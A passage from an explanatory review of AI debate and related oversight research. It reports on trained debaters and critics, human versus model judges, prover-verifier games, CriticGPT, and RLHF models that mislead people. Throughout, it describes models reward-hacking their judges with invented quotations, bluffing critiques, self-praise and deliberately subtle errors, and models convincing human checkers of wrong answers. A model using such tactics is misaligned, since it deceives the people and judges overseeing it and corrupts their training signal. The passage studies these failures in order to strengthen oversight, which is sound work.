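Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards would overcome instructions to be dishonest. They told the proposer to solve each problem in private, then write a solution containing one subtle mistake that changed the answer. In some runs they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones.

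At first the proposer obeyed, though often clumsily. It sometimes revealed that it was answering wrongly on purpose by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one case, it had to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. It tried several cases, found that none worked, and then answered 1,024.

The judge rejected this answer, but only after lengthy reasoning. It miscalculated the eighth root, stated that 1,024 was the known correct answer (the correct answer is 4,096), and eventually worked out that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. This was the standard judge, so even the standard judge could reach correct verdicts almost by accident.

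As training continued, the proposer came to ignore the instruction and solved problems normally. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, both in debate and under RLAIF, probably because it was easier to convince the judge by solving a problem correctly than by hiding a mistake. Debate was again more robust than RLAIF, but the proposer learned to ignore the instruction under RLAIF too.

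The misleading instructions even delayed the hacking under RLAIF with the weakened judge. The proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore them. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer's rewards were already high by then, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge.

Training did not correct the critic in the same way. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge kept believing them. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

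An instruction in a prompt is a mild test because the model had no lasting tendency to underperform for training to remove. In experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, models unlearned deliberate underperformance more slowly when the judge was weaker or the debates were longer.

### Training critics on the correct answers

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main experiment. To find out whether the critic could have done better, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

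The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble passing on what it knew. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic needs to be good at classifying answers, but this skill may not be enough if the judge is hard to persuade.

Kenton and colleagues think the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. This critic also had to persuade the judge to accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones, which is harder than only attacking, as a critic does in an ordinary debate.

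The rule that only the final answer counts may have made persuasion even harder. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so proving that one step is wrong doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The judge may have to solve the whole problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. In the example with the cubic equation, the judge tried repeatedly to find the true minimum, failed, and ruled against the proposer because of the flawed step.

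### Alternatives that did not work

Kenton and colleagues also looked for ways to prevent reward hacking that didn't require an opponent. In one test, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one. The researchers expected a correct solution to make a wrong one look less convincing, but the proposer hacked this judge faster than it hacked the judge in ordinary RLAIF. Comparing solutions trained the proposer more efficiently to produce what the judge preferred, but those preferences still depended on things other than correctness.

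In another test, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster, perhaps because the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

Two variants of debate, one that allowed draws and one with a frozen critic, also did no better than RLAIF in preliminary tests. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In training, unlike in search, the proposer can learn which objections a frozen critic makes and how to avoid them. This could explain the apparent conflict with the earlier search experiments, in which an ordinary critique helped about as much as the strongest of ten. But the frozen-critic test was preliminary and reported without figures, so it remains open whether the critic has to train too.

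### Why the MATS judge did worse

In both experiments, the critic learned to attack nearly every solution, but only the judge in the MATS experiment became much less accurate under debate. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

Google DeepMind trained a more capable model and updated all of its weights. A stronger critic may find more real errors and so depend less on bluffing, while a stronger proposer may write solutions that are easier to defend. Neither team trained models of different strengths while keeping everything else the same, so the results can't show how much model strength mattered.

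**Task difficulty.** The MATS proposer could already solve most of its problems, so an honest critic had few errors to find. In Google DeepMind's experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong when accuracy peaked, so a critic could win more often by pointing out real errors. But harder problems can also make a judge easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models trained against language-model judges exploited them only on hard problems. Difficulty and model strength both changed between the two experiments, so the data can't separate their effects.

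The evidence about the judge's role is better, because both teams varied the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, the same model on the same problems started using invented quotations and capital letters, and the judge accepted them. When the MATS team used a stronger judge, the verdicts got worse more slowly. So a weak judge makes bluffing more effective, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the MATS team's stronger judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions.

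Word limits are a strong candidate for explaining why the results differed. A MATS critic could use 768 tokens per turn, which is well over 500 words and several times what Google DeepMind allowed. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic became dominant even with Google DeepMind's model and standard judge. However, a limit alone doesn't prevent bluffing when the judge is weak.

The judges' instructions may also have mattered. Google DeepMind's judge ruled only on the final answer, so the MATS critic's complaint about incomplete proofs should not have counted there. Speaking last is a less likely explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's two-turn debates.

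The data can therefore show that judge strength and word limits affect judge hacking, but not how much each contributed to the difference between the two experiments. Repeating the MATS runs with critiques of at most 100 words would be an easy first step toward measuring this. If the critic still persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, the word limit could not be the main reason for Google DeepMind's better result.

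## Whether people can follow and judge the arguments

The judges in the MATS and Google DeepMind experiments were language models, so the experiments don't show how people would cope with the trained debaters. No published study appears to have asked people to judge debaters trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained debaters this way in 2023 but used no human judges, as Khan and colleagues point out. Arnesen and colleagues used a model trained on people's verdicts as the judge. The closest test may be the 2019 experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which people read single sentences picked by trained agents.

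The time that human judging takes is probably one reason. Each training step in the MATS experiment used 512 debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), human judges took about 11 minutes per session. At that speed, one training step would take 94 hours of reading, and 100 steps would take about 9,400. Testing a model after training would take much less time. The MATS team has published debates on 20 questions from six points in training, and people could judge those.

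The remaining evidence is indirect. People have judged debates between models not trained to debate, and have checked solutions and critiques from models trained in related ways.

Following an argument, judging it correctly and noticing the tactic behind it are different things. The Google DeepMind proposer's solution to the problem about the secretary's letters is easy to follow, but a reader could agree with every step and still miss the cases it leaves out. A reader of the MATS critiques might notice the harsh language and still not know whether the solution was correct. People can also reach the right verdict without following the argument closely. In Khan and colleagues' study, most of the judges who answered a survey said they had relied mainly on quotations. Nearly all the studies measure only the judges' verdicts.

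### People judging debates between models

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and, after a training phase, kept 21 as judges. The researchers selected them for agreement with the other judges and for well-explained verdicts, not for correct answers. The judges answered questions about stories they could not read. They saw either three rounds of debate between copies of GPT-4-Turbo or an assigned consultancy with the same total word limit. They gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

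| What the judge saw | People's accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the model judge under every method, and the difference was largest in consultancy. By the formula for assigned consultancy, a true answer was 56 percentage points more likely than a false one to convince people, but only 8 points more likely to convince the model judge. Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge but by only 10 with people, so an experiment that used only the model judge would have overstated debate's advantage for people.

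Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as judges who read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge direct the debate toward whatever is still unclear. The result also counts against Michael and colleagues' suggestion that questions were one reason debate worked in their experiment, although the debaters in that experiment were people and may have given better answers.

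Judges were right more often when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If judges were right on 88% of all the questions, they were right on only about 77% of the discarded ones. A developer could use such a threshold to decide which debates need a second judge.

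These results depend heavily on the judges being able to trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an alternative story in which that answer was correct, and the judge could not tell that it was false. They expect debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

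The experiment also can't show how accurately people judge as debaters become more persuasive. In the tournament where stronger debaters made judges more accurate, the judges were models. Michael and colleagues suggest that on some questions, the best strategy for both sides may produce arguments too complex for the judge to understand, ending in a stalemate. Short debates about stories probably wouldn't reveal this.

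### Readers who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment assessed debates about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, on which few people have a view. The researchers note that the judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment did not test whether debate works on people with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

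Rahman and colleagues tested whether people could judge arguments about COVID-19 claims. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims, before and after questioning either two debaters or one consultant who had been assigned a side. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies.

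Many people changed their answers under consultancy, but they did so in both directions, so the overall change was small. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when the consultant's answer was true and in 63% when it was false. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one. People who accepted the scientific consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

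Debate also raised the sceptics' accuracy, from 62% to 69%. But consultancy raised it from 59.3% to 64.3%, and the difference between the two final accuracies was not statistically significant.

People were also better at knowing when they were right after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the penalty that Guan and Hou used to train their estimator, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

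Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as "mirror life", and had each participant judge only one debate. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group's accuracy also started below 50%. If that was partly bad luck in guessing, its accuracy would have tended to rise when people answered again, even without a debate.

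Confident verdicts were less reliable in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in Khan and colleagues'. About a quarter of the verdicts Carro and colleagues collected had at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were wrong. Their judges had no training and no verified quotations, and either could explain the difference.

People might also do better by simply trusting the model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help were less accurate than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, participants who also saw a short argument for each answer did better in the rare cases where the model was wrong, which are the cases where supervision matters. Some people also overcame a wrong answer by questioning the model until it gave them useful information.

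### Training solutions to be easy to check

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Their method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
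2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its "helpful" role it has to reach the right answer, and in its "sneaky" role it has to reach a wrong one.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, and the process repeats.

Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, even though the verifier was becoming harder to fool.

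Probably the most relevant result for debate is that some of what a model learned about convincing a small verifier also worked on people, whether the answer was true or false. The verifier could learn from the sneaky solutions between rounds, but the people could not, and neither can a frozen judge.

The method lowers accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. A solution that is easy to check may leave out shortcuts the model would otherwise use, and a single model has to learn both to solve problems correctly and to write solutions that are easy to check.

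Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by using separate models. They first train a "solver" to be correct. A "translator" then rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and is penalised if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator knows the correct answer but writes convincing solutions for a wrong one.

If v is the verifier's estimate that a solution is correct, a checkable translator needs a verifier with two properties:

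- completeness: v = 1 whenever the translator's answer is correct
- soundness: v = 0 for every solution with a wrong answer

Soundness is harder to establish because it covers every wrong solution that any model could write, but training can test the verifier only on those the sneaky translator finds.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the original method was right 22.3% of the time. They suspect it did badly partly because the model could not reason before writing its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured during training, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

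The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. A clearer version of a wrong solution could help a reader find the mistake, or it could make the solution look more professional. When Elasky and colleagues tested model judges on logic puzzles, the proposer's explanation gave the judge a useful structure for recognising a correct answer, but it also made wrong answers easier to accept.

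These methods train the verifier on known answers, so they can't replace debate. They could still help if the habit of writing checkable solutions carried over to problems without answer keys. Debaters could also train this way before debating, so that both sides begin with arguments people can follow.

### Training on people's approval

Ordinary training from human feedback, without any debate, can make a model's answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people limited time to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems from before and after such training. After training, the model convinced people more often without being right more often, and people accepted more of its wrong answers.

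This was close to what debate researchers call open consultancy, with human judges. The result is therefore the best available evidence about what people would face if developers trained consultants by reinforcement learning.

The tactics were subtle. On the reading questions, the model supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tried but failed on other inputs. Running a few tests is a sensible way to check code, but when those tests pass, there is no sign of a trick.

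The Google DeepMind proposer learned cruder tactics under RLAIF, such as including an approving review of its own solution and the words "Easy win", which would impress few human readers. The difference suggests that a model learns whatever works on the source of its reward, so tactics learned from a model judge may be easier for people to see through than tactics learned from human judges. But the tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

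Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' result as an example of the weaknesses of a fixed source of reward, and present debate as a way to keep the judge reliable during training. They showed that debate does this for a model judge, but showing it for people would require repeating Wen and colleagues' test on a model trained by debate to see whether people still accepted more wrong answers.

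### Critics that help human reviewers

There is more evidence about whether people can use a model's critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some in summaries that other people had written to mislead.

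Saunders and colleagues also asked models whether an answer was flawed, and separately asked them for a critique that would show a person the flaw. The models were better at recognising flawed answers than at pointing out the flaws, and larger models did not clearly close the gap.

A critic that recognises a flaw but can't explain it is of little help to a judge. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on correct answers was slow to learn to persuade, which may have been because it had this problem or because the judge was hard to persuade. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking human readers to restate the flaw in their own words before giving a verdict.

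OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code by reinforcement learning from human feedback (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). People inserted bugs into model-written code and described each one, so the researchers knew which faults to look for. People then rated critiques of the code, and a reward model learned from their ratings. The trained critic caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code.

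CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones. These critiques resemble the spurious ones in debate training, but CriticGPT had less incentive to produce them. Its reward came from people's ratings of the critique, so an invented bug could lower its reward if the rater noticed. In debate, an invented bug lowers the critic's reward only if the judge sees through it.

Thorough critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated several critiques and picked the one with the highest total of

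reward model's score + b × number of passages criticised

where b is a bonus for thoroughness. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.7 and criticises five. With b = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the program picks the shorter critique. With b = 0.15, they are 1.30 and 1.45, and it picks the longer one.

Kenton and colleagues' word limit involves a similar tradeoff but is cruder. A bonus like OpenAI's might be more flexible, but a critic trained by debate could learn to exploit both the reward model and the judge.

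People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they could recognise at least some of its false accusations. But they were reviewing code, which they could read and run, and they knew enough to check a specific claim about it. A judge who can't check the subject matter would have a harder time. The reviewers were also asked to write a good review, which gave them a reason to examine each accusation instead of only counting them.

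Newer work on trained critics mostly hasn't used human reviewers. RLAC uses an external validator to check the critic's claims, and the MATS and Google DeepMind experiments used models as judges. The CriticGPT results are therefore still among the best evidence about how people respond to a critic trained by reinforcement learning, but CriticGPT had no opponent and was not rewarded for getting correct work rejected.

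### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Researchers use model judges because they are fast and cheap, and often treat them as substitutes for people. Bowman's slides for the *alignment workshop 2023* called them "likely a good proxy for humans during training". Kenton and colleagues used them as stand-ins for human judges in their 2024 experiments. Michael was more doubtful that year. He said models "aren't really that great at judging and debating". He also said debate would probably need many people in the loop and as much investment as companies already put into human feedback.

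Model judges can be less or more accurate than people, so researchers can't assume that substituting them for people gives conservative results. GPT-4-Turbo was 12 points less accurate than people at judging Khan and colleagues' debates. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a model judge with no special instructions was right 69.8% of the time after debate, almost the same as people's 70.1%. Models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

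A model that judges debates as accurately as people do may still be a poor substitute for them. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could make mistakes on different questions and disagree 60% of the time. Training makes this problem worse because it rewards arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes. A debater trained against one judge may learn nothing about the other's weaknesses, or it may learn to exploit a weakness that both share.

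People and model judges have both favoured longer arguments, and the order of the two sides has affected both groups' verdicts. Researchers usually deal with a model's order bias by having it judge the debate in both orders and averaging the results. This is harder with people, who remember the first reading, so each order needs different readers.

Models also respond differently from people when they hold a false belief. Carro and colleagues gave model judges false general beliefs through their instructions and then showed them debates. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The sceptical people in Rahman and colleagues' study started at 62% accuracy. A model told to believe something false may treat the belief as an instruction, whereas a mistaken person usually wants to be right.

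The problem without such instructions is that models often already know the answers. The stronger model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right about 85–93% of the time before reading anything, so debate could add little. Small open models had more room to improve but did not, and the accuracy of the worst affected, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates. None of these models is much like a person who doesn't know the subject but can follow an argument about it.

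Combining the verdicts of several judges also helped people more than models. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of groups of people, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 54%, which could be due to chance, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. A vote corrects mistakes only when judges make different ones, and copies of one model will often make the same mistake. A developer who replaces a group of human judges with copies of one model therefore loses much of the benefit of voting.

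Kenton and colleagues acknowledge another limit to using models as substitutes for human judges. Their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training, so the experiments might miss failures that would occur when people judge a much more capable AI. They also point out that AI companies may use older models to judge newer ones. Experiments like theirs would then test the real arrangement more directly.

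But somebody still has to decide whether a model judge is good enough. Fine-tuning a model on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did, could bring its judgments closer to people's. They might not stay close, because the debaters will change and produce arguments unlike any that the people judged. A developer could test for this by having people judge a sample of debates from each stage of training. If the model judge and the people increasingly disagreed, the developer would know that the debaters had found arguments that persuaded one but not the other, but might not be able to tell which verdict was right without a known answer.
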